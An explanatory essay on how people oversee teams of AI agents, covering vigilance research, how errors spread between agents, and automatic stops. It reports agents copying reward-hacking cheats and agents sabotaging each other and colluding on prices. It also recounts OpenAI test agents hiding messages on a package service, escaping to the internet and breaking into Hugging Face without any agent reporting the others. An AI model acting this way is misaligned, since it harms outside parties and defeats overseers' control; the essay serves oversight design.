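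People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. For displays that contained a T, statistical models predicted accuracy far better when they included mind wandering, and adding prevalence to those models did not improve the fit.

This is good evidence that attention matters, but weaker evidence that mind wandering is the main cause of misses in every setting. Participants reported their own thoughts, and nobody controlled when their minds wandered. Participants who suspected they had just missed a target might also have been more likely to say they had been distracted, although Dewis and colleagues tried to limit this by giving no feedback on answers.

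It is hard for a manager to tell from approval times whether reviewers are paying attention. A very quick approval can be a sign that the engineer didn't read the request, but an engineer who approves slowly may not have read it either. When people's minds wandered, they took longer to answer that a display contained no target.

### Automation that behaves consistently

In Mackworth's and Wolfe's experiments, the person did all the searching. An overseer more often supervises a machine that catches most problems, and has to deal with the ones it misses.

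In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) put 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Each person used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. If the system missed a malfunction, the person had ten seconds to notice the faulty gauge and press a key.

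Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the automation always caught 14, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest it switched between 14 and nine every ten minutes. After the first ten minutes, participants whose automation varied caught significantly more of the malfunctions it had missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after about 40 minutes, while the rate for participants whose automation stayed constant remained low.

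When the automation's reliability stayed constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people found the malfunctions it missed. People whose automation caught only nine of the 16 malfunctions had seven to find every ten minutes, but they did no better than those who had two. This makes the prevalence effect an unlikely explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues thought instead that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then stop questioning it.

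For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The people who had worked with constant automation improved but never caught up with those who had worked with varying automation. Neither group did better at the joystick or fuel tasks, so the people with varying automation hadn't detected more malfunctions by neglecting their other work.

In two experiments with 40 people in all, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*) found that people who had other tasks to do missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently in both cases.

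An engineer who watches the agents while she answers email and writes her own code is in a similar position to the people who missed failures in the gauge experiment. Taking away her other work might help more than telling her to be careful. Some risk would remain, because even people who only watch get worse at noticing problems over time (the vigilance decrement), and the gauge experiment lasted only four half-hour sessions.

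This doesn't mean a firm should make its agents less reliable on purpose, because someone who catches 80% of a machine's failures may let more harm through than someone who catches 30% of a much smaller number of failures. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that the problem could persist with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but they tested nothing above 87.5%.

### Complacency and automation bias

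Complacency and automation bias are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Complacency is about how much someone checks. Automation bias, a term Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced in the 1990s, means following an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself.

If the engineer skips the refund helper's transcript because its work has been fine for weeks, that may be complacency. If she opens the refund code, feels unsure about the amounts, and then accepts the checker's approval of the change instead of consulting the payment provider's manual, that is automation bias.

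Researchers divide errors from automation bias into two kinds. A person makes an omission error when she fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error when she does something wrong because the machine recommended it. Omission errors look much like complacency. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

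Separating complacency from automation bias still helps when choosing a remedy. A reminder to open more transcripts could reduce complacency, but the engineer might open every one and agree with whatever the checker decided. To counter automation bias, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agents, and the shop's tests couldn't provide it.

### When it makes sense to look less

The experiments on complacency counted missed failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone don't show that someone was complacent. A person watching several things has to divide her attention, and she should look less often at the sources that rarely need her. Even if she divides it perfectly, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. They object that to call such behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted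 in *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance).

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose the engineer recognises any fault she looks at. Looking is then worthwhile if:

chance that a correctable fault is there × cost of missing it > cost of looking

Suppose a supervisor needs two minutes to check the recent work of an AI agent that handles refunds, and she can correct a mistake only within ten minutes of when it happens. If the agent makes one serious mistake every ten hours, each check has a 1 in 60 chance of finding one, so checking is worthwhile if missing a mistake is worse than losing two hours of work. If the agent makes one every 1,000 hours, the chance falls to 1 in 6,000, and checking is worthwhile only if missing a mistake is worse than losing 200 hours of work.

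In the second case, an engineer who never looks may be using her time well, even though she will miss every mistake the helper makes. But she has to count the customers' and the firm's losses as well as her own repair time. A night of refunds at a hundred times the right amount could easily cost more than 200 hours of her pay. If looking isn't worth two minutes of her time but the possible harm is still unacceptable, the firm needs an automatic safeguard or a longer window.

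Moray and Inagaki's argument also suggests that a better test for complacency is to compare how often a person looks with how often she should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this comparison for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. According to the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have.

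That counts against the idea that they had adjusted sensibly to a reliable machine. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. So neither complacency nor perfect use of their attention explains their poor monitoring well.

The details of the 1992 experiment support Moray and Inagaki to some extent. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also said that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Participants who looked at the gauges less often were therefore partly following instructions. But everyone received the same instructions, so they can't explain why people with constant automation did so much worse than the others.

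### Is complacency a real explanation?

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency and situation awareness folk models, familiar labels that seem to explain an accident but mostly rename it. An investigator may write that the engineer missed the bad note because she was complacent. If his only evidence of complacency is that she missed the note, he has explained nothing, and no further fact could prove him wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that people apply such labels to situations very different from the ones in which researchers first used them.

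Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that these concepts are supported by many experiments, make predictions that could prove false, and describe something other than how well a person performs.

The reply seems stronger for situation awareness than for complacency. An experimenter can pause a simulation and ask people what is going on, to measure their awareness independently of their performance. The early complacency experiments had no comparable measure. They showed that consistent automation led people to miss more failures, and the researchers inferred complacency from those misses.

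It is probably sensible for a firm to use the word to name a risk, but not to accept it as the finding of an investigation. After the wrong refunds, an investigator can ask how often the engineer opened the refund helper's transcript, what else she had to do that evening, and whether someone who read the note would have noticed anything wrong. The answers may show that she checked too little, or they may equally show that the firm gave her twelve agents and no reason to open that transcript.

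### From dials to agent logs

The engineer works under most of the conditions that made people miss things in these experiments. Serious faults are rare, she has other work, and the agents' output looks much the same from day to day. But reading an agent team's log differs from watching a dial in several ways, some of which probably make the job harder.

A double step on a dial looks different from a single one, and a tool looks different from a bird, but the shop's note on cents had no visible fault. It was a clear, grammatical sentence that a more alert reader would have found just as plausible. To catch the mistake, the engineer had to know or look up what was in the provider's manual and compare it with the note. Breaks and a quieter office may help her concentrate, but they can't give her that knowledge.

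A separate experiment in the 1992 report suggests that complicated work may be harder to supervise. The researchers automated one task at a time and later asked people which oddities in the automation they had noticed. People reported 50% of the oddities in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task, and 25% in fuel management, the most complex of the three. Only six people supervised each task, so this evidence is weak.

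Mackworth's participants also knew that the signal was a double step, but nobody can tell the engineer exactly what to look for. An agent's next serious mistake might be a wrong unit, a deleted file or a misunderstood instruction, and she may never have seen one like it. She could therefore miss more, as the game players did with the rarest items.

The rarity of failures could also lead an overseer to report too much. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series that ran from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple ones blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. An overseer told only to flag anything concerning may therefore lower her threshold for flagging as the agents improve, and spend her day on trivial objections.

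The engineer also faces a different time limit from the radiologist. A message between agents stays in the log, so in principle she can read it as slowly as a radiologist reads a scan, but she can act on what she learns only until the intervention window closes.

She may also get little feedback, although feedback improved performance in Mackworth's experiments. A customer who receives too little money will probably complain, but one who receives slightly too much may not. If she never learns about most of her misses, she has no reason to think she is checking too little, and over the months she may lose some of the skill that checking requires.

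A log of agents solving problems is more interesting than a pointer going round a dial, and an engineer who takes part in the work may stay attentive for longer. She can also ask questions, search the record and run her own tests, which Mackworth's participants could not do.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how well people detect faults over a long watch of AI agents, or compared detection of rare and common faults in an agent team's logs. The closest is an experiment on silent defects in coding agents' work. The older studies give a company good reason to expect its engineer to miss faults, and to limit both the length of a watch and the other work done during it. But they are not enough to predict whether the engineer will miss 10% of the serious faults or 70%.

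## How faults spread between agents before anyone looks

The radiologists and gauge watchers in those experiments had to find faults that didn't spread. In an agent team, other agents may pick up a fault and build on it while the overseer is reading something else. Some faults come from how two or more agents affect each other and aren't in any one message, so an overseer who judged every message correctly could still miss them.

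### When the next agent takes an error as fact

The helper that told the others to use cents may have had a reason, such as a comment in the old code, but its note gave only the conclusion. The refund helper then had the note as evidence, and the helper that wrote the tests had the note plus refund code that agreed with it. By evening five helpers' files agreed with one another, and the engineer could easily have taken that as confirmation that the note was right. She would have found no fault in any single file, since each was correct if the note was.

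*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes something similar among agents estimating the probability of an outcome. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

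In August 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on both problems with groups of Claude models. To test how easily an agent believes a bad source, the researchers had one make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar, but the researchers had not warned it that a source might be unreliable. When the lies were more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

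The other experiment tested whether a group listens to the one member who knows something important. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

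Anthropic points out that simply making agents more or less trusting can't fix both problems. More sceptical agents would do better against the lying scout but would be quicker to dismiss a lone colleague who has the decisive fact. The engineer has the same difficulty when she reads a single message, because without the provider's manual she can't tell a mistaken helper from the only helper that has read it.

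### From one agent to a thousand in 200 seconds

Suppose one agent adopts a false statement, and every agent that holds it passes it to one new agent every 20 seconds. Two agents hold it after 20 seconds, four after 40 and eight after a minute. After 200 seconds the number has doubled ten times, to 1,024.

At 70% utilisation, the shop's engineer took an average of 1 minute 45 seconds to reach a request and another 45 seconds to judge it. If the first faulty message had raised an alert, 128 agents would have had the error by the time she decided.

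Checking messages slows the growth. If a check catches some of the messages that carry the error, the average number of agents holding it is:

agents = (2 − share of messages caught)^(seconds ÷ 20)

Splitting the agents into groups that don't communicate puts a ceiling on the number instead. The table compares the two for 1,024 agents.

| Arrangement | After 100 seconds | After 200 seconds | Time until all 1,024 hold it |
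|---|---|---|---|
| No check, one group | 32 | 1,024 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Check catches half | 8 | 58 | 6 minutes |
| Check catches nine in ten | 2 | 3 | 24 minutes |
| No check, 16 groups of 64 | 32 | 64 | Never |

Even the check that catches nine messages in ten only slows the spread, because the agents that hold the error keep sending it. The error dies out only if those agents are corrected too. Corrections would need to reach more than half of them every 20 seconds without a check, but only about one in eleven with this one.

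Keeping agents in separate groups limits the damage from an error even if nobody has recognised it. But it also prevents the groups from sharing useful discoveries or warnings, and the error could still spread through a single file that two groups both read.

The example is simpler than a real team in important ways. A note in a shared file reaches every agent that opens it, so an error can spread to dozens of agents at once. Later, the spread slows because agents increasingly contact others that already have the error. The check also has to use information the agents don't have, which the shop's tests did not do.

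Not every agent believes what it reads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread as a probability that each agent has adopted a false statement. The paper calls the result false consensus when the affected share of the team stays above a set threshold for several rounds. An error can also fade as it passes along a chain of agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures this with a ratio that is below 1 if the agents weaken the error and above 1 if they amplify it.

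A firm that looks only at its team's final answers won't know which is happening. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how each agent responds to errors in what it receives, and used this to predict how errors would affect the whole team. Across three base models and six ways of organising the agents, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, compared with 0.47 for a method that left out the individual agents. Before the job starts, a firm could therefore learn something useful by testing how its agents respond to false messages.

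### When agents copy a teammate's cheat

Agents can pick up behavior from one another as well as facts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents in total, fixing the designs and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this rule and made the faulty test pass.

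Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

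Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because the word "accepted" acts as permission and because the cheat gives them a method that works. A rejection removes the permission, but agents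 can still see the method.

The effect also outlasted the problem that caused it. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent may therefore remove most of the effect, at least if the notes don't pass it on.

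To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, growing by about 40% each round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

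Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. This fits the idea that tighter groups limit the spread of a fault, but the experiment was too small to show whether they do. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so agents don't always copy a planted cheater.

When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. The timing of warnings also mattered. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. If the engineer's checker approves a bad change, a helper that objects five minutes later may be too late.

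A careful reader could have spotted any one of these cheats, as the AI reviewer did, but couldn't have worked out from it how many other agents had adopted the idea or where it started. Searching for copied text wouldn't have helped, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work. Honest agents in the study had no way to pass the test, whereas most agents at the shop can succeed by doing the job properly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a firm shouldn't assume that choosing a particular developer's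 models protects it.

### When agents block or undo each other's work

Suppose the shop's checkout helper is waiting for the refund helper to settle the name of a data field. The refund helper is waiting for the customer records, and the records helper is waiting for the checkout page. Each posts a sensible message saying what it needs. The engineer would have to read all three messages together to see that none of the helpers can proceed.

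When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, the agents jammed it with requests. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Repeating a request is reasonable for one agent, and a person reading a single request would not have learned much about the problem.

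Agents can also get into open conflict without anyone intending it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's.

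The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of them, though Mythos models often locked the others out first. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent forcing the others out or didn't end at all. The agents were in conflict because their instructions were incompatible, but each agent's instructions were ordinary on their own, so someone had to compare all three sets to find the cause.

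Agents can also lose work without fighting, which can be harder to notice. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In the largest teams, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the game because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. An overseer who counted only proposed changes would have overestimated the progress of these models, the oldest tested. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. The games were bad whichever model built them, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

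Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects and ran into similar failures. In a repeated game in which agents could cooperate or betray each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. This tendency weakens the protection that separate groups gave in the doubling example. If one helper gets cents wrong because of the provider's old manual, a helper in each of the 16 groups may well make the same mistake.

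Cutting off communication also failed to stop agents from fixing prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. An overseer who checked a single listing would have seen only its price, not that the sellers' prices matched.

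Working together has benefits. In a further experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266, while agents working independently found 21. This comparison overstates the benefit of teamwork, because the team used about four times as much computing, measured in text generated, and could look anywhere in the code. Within the parts that the independent agents had to search, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found flaws the other missed. The task also suited a team because an agent that overlooked a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. At the shop, a similar oversight would have spoiled other agents' work, because the refund code depends on the note and the tests depend on both.

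### When the evidence is in many logs

Suppose an investigator asks which agent caused the wrong refunds. The first helper wrote a note but never handled any money. The refund helper followed the note, and the test helper tested what the note described. The checker accepted work that had passed its tests. The lead agent never asked anyone to consult the provider's manual, but the logs don't record that omission. Each agent did roughly what its task required, a situation Reid and colleagues call illegibility.

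Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of earlier agent teams into 14 kinds, in three classes:

- *System design.* An agent disobeys its task specification, for instance, or repeats steps it has already done.
- *Misalignment between agents.* An agent fails to ask for clarification or ignores what another agent has told it.
- *Task verification.* Nobody checks the output, or the check is too weak to catch the mistake.

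The shop's failure belongs in all three classes because the lead's plan left out the manual, no helper questioned the note, and the tests repeated the note's error. The records that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines. At ten words a line, one record would take ten hours to read, plus the time needed to work out how its parts fit together.

Their teams ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are far behind today's, so the failure rates they found are probably out of date. Their classes of failure were still in use in 2026, when *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* used them to label the forecasting cases described above. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a later version of the dataset covers more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems for running agents, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all the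 failures. Anthropic's results partly support that conclusion. Newer models merged more of their code and made peace more often, but most of the models still did badly when only one agent in the group had the decisive fact.

The investigator at the shop can at least open every log. When agents belong to different companies, each company keeps its own records private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares such teams with those that Cemri and colleagues studied. It finds that some failures get worse, such as a lead agent not asking for clarification. It also finds new failures, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability the task needs. If the payment provider ran its own agent, the engineer might never learn what it had told her helpers or why.

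### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These were the roughly 1,200 agents Davenport cited in arguing for small teams. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, shows that staff noticed parts of the problem several times before they understood the whole. Agents had left messages for one another on an internal software package service, which OpenAI had not meant them to use that way.

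| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message to other agents on the package service | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that it need not stop |
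| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, took the service offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI reports no response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off, without knowing whose they were |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
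| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI-assisted monitoring with discovering the intrusion. The monitoring system used a language model to sort security signals, and the connection between several of them revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 logged events, and finished in hours a reconstruction that it says would usually take days. It still didn't know which model had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

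Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after the first leak from its servers. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible nine days after that leak, and began shutting the tests down 22 days after the June alert.

The agents' speed explains only part of this delay. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI had two weeks to prevent the break-in. The responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand that it existed or what it meant. The June alert led to no repairs, and although the 5 July alert did, agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

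Speed mattered more after 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of two AI safety research groups, found that more than 50 agents had joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. If that means three hours, the number doubled about every half hour, much slower than in the 20-second example but still too fast for a team that meets once a day to keep up with. On 11 July, less than 12 hours passed between the first leak from Hugging Face's servers and an agent being able to run commands on them.

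Even afterwards, METR's investigators could not read the whole record themselves. They had six days on site to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR also found that over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents limited cheating, but Vaid had planted those agents and told them to speak up.

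## Setting limits and automatic stops that act faster than people

An overseer may have less time to act than the two weeks OpenAI had after its June alert. Before a firm starts a team of agents, it can work out whether a person could stop them in time. If not, the firm needs limits that take effect automatically.

### Can a person stop the agents in time?

A human stop is useful only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to halt < intervention window

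Suppose the shop's helper posts its note about cents at 3 pm and the first wrong refund goes out at 11 pm. If the engineer needs 10 minutes to understand the problem, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to halt the payments, she has until 10:44 pm to notice it. That is plenty of time if something draws her attention to the note. But if new code goes live as soon as the checker accepts it, and customers get their refunds within a minute of asking, the first wrong refund could go out less than 16 minutes after the note, too soon for her to stop it even if she saw the note immediately.

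Larger teams of agents do far more in the same time. If 1,000 agents each act once every five seconds, they take 200 actions a second. A halt that needs 35 seconds to take effect lets through 7,000 actions. If the overseer first takes ten minutes to notice the problem and another 15 to understand it and decide what to do, the agents take 300,000 more. Most of these actions will be harmless, such as opening a file. But if one in 10,000 does irreversible damage, the team will take about 30 damaging actions before it stops, with an average of less than one in the final 35 seconds.

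The halt itself can also be a small part of the delay in practice. When an OpenAI research model reached an outside system in September 2026, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff needed about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. In that time, the 1,000 agents in the example would have taken about two million actions.

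The condition also has to hold when people respond slowly. If the engineer usually answers an alert in three minutes but takes 40 when she is asleep, a firm that runs agents at night should plan for 40 minutes.

When agents act too fast for a person to step in, she can still set a rule in advance. For example, if she decides on Monday that no refund above 500 euros may leave the account, the software can hold one back on Thursday night while she sleeps. The rule reflects her judgement, but she made that judgement without seeing Thursday's refund, so the rule will stop some harmless refunds and let some harmful ones through.

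### Kinds of limit and what they cost

Isolation means that agents work in a sealed environment where they can't reach anything valuable. The shop could give its helpers invented customers and a dummy payment service, so that a mistake about cents would pay out only imaginary money. But sealed agents can't look things up either, so isolation makes the mistake more likely if the provider's manual is on the web and nobody has copied it into the environment. The finished code also has to handle real payments eventually, so for a job like this isolation only postpones part of the risk.

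Narrow permissions let agents work in the real system but limit what they can do. The refund helper might be able to edit the refund code but not issue a refund. Somebody has to predict what each helper will need, and if she allows too little, the helpers add more requests to her queue. Permissions also don't stop a helper from doing an allowed task badly. The helper that got the refund amounts wrong needed permission to edit the refund code to do its job.

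A spending cap limits the loss. Suppose the shop normally pays 200 refunds a day, averaging 40 euros each, or 8,000 euros a day. A daily cap of 12,000 euros would let through three mistaken refunds of 4,000 euros and then block every later refund that day, including the correct ones. A cap of 500 euros per refund would block the first mistaken refund, but also any correct refund above 500 euros. Neither cap would catch the opposite mistake, in which a customer due 40 euros receives 40 cents. To catch both mistakes, the software could compare each refund with the bank's record of what the customer paid. The shop's own records wouldn't work for this, because if the software misread 4,000 cents as 4,000 euros there too, the amounts would match.

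Firms can also cap how fast agents act. If the 1,000 agents could act only once every 50 seconds, they would take 12,000 actions in ten minutes instead of 120,000, but the job might take ten times as long. Slowing only the actions that are hard to undo usually causes less delay.

Staged execution gives people more time to intervene. The shop could hold every refund for 12 hours, which would give the engineer until morning to find the mistake but make customers wait. It could also switch a few customers to the new code first and keep the old version ready. A small trial is good at exposing faults that affect everybody, like the one with cents, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the code mishandled one refund in 500, a trial of 20 refunds would have only about a 4% chance of including a bad one. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at any stage, and others get harder to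 undo as more agents build on them.

A threshold pause stops the work when a measurement goes too high. The shop might freeze payouts if refunds in the past ten minutes add up to more than 1,000 euros, when the usual figure is about 55. This would block the first refund of 4,000 euros only if the software checked the total before sending the money. It would not catch a fault that added five euros to every refund. A lower threshold would catch more faults but cause more false alarms.

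Each of these stops needs a safe state, one the system can stay in for hours without the harm growing. For the shop, this could mean sending new orders through the old provider, holding all payouts, and finishing or reversing the conversion of any half-converted customer records. The firm would have to keep the old provider's contract and code working until the change was complete. Some futures exchanges have a safe state built in. When prices move too far too quickly on CME Group's exchange, its *Velocity Logic* can stop trades in the related options for a few seconds, while customers can still enter, change and cancel most orders. CME Group intends this to help the market find sensible prices again.

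### The crash of 6 May 2010

Fast programs were doing much of the trading on stock markets years before anyone ran teams of AI agents, and investigators have documented the failures in detail. These programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than AI agents, but they too affected each other faster than people could follow.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the joint report on what followed by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, selling by the fund, high-frequency traders and others drove the price down by about 3%. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell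 very quickly and hold little for long. With few other buyers, these programs began to sell contracts to each other, passing the same positions rapidly back and forth in what the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

The regulators warned that high trading volume is not a reliable sign that a market has plenty of buyers, especially when prices are moving sharply. Anyone watching the volume could have misjudged the market, and an overseer who judges an agent team by how many messages it exchanges could make a similar mistake.

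At 2:45:28, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buy and sell offers, normally a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points. According to CME Group testimony, this triggered an automatic rule that paused trading for five seconds. When the market reopened, the gap was back to a quarter of a point, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

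No person could have diagnosed the problem in half a second, or in the five seconds of the pause. The pause seems to have helped because it gave other traders and their programs time to place new orders, some from buyers who thought the price was too low. But if the shop's agents stopped for five seconds, they would still rely on the note about cents afterwards, because nobody would have brought in better information during the pause.

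We also can't be sure how much the pause contributed to the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway. The pause didn't protect the rest of the market either. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the broad indexes rebounded within about 90 seconds, but individual stocks took around 20 minutes. Some shares traded at a penny or less and others at as much as $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. CME Group (2010) cited the episode in urging regulators to require similar brief pauses in the other markets.

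People still dispute the cause of the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes market participants who did not accept that the mutual fund's sale set it off. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and that they traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before. If so, a monitor that compared each program with its own past behaviour would have detected nothing unusual. The exchange's rule responded to the price, which reflected the combined effect of all the programs. A team of agents needs some similar limits on its combined results, such as money paid out or records deleted, because these can be harmful even when each agent is behaving normally.

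### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had no such limit on the system that failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it failed. A technician installing new software on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting in the new orders activated this old code, which no longer kept count of the shares it had already bought or sold.

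The faulty server received 212 small customer orders and kept trading on them after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

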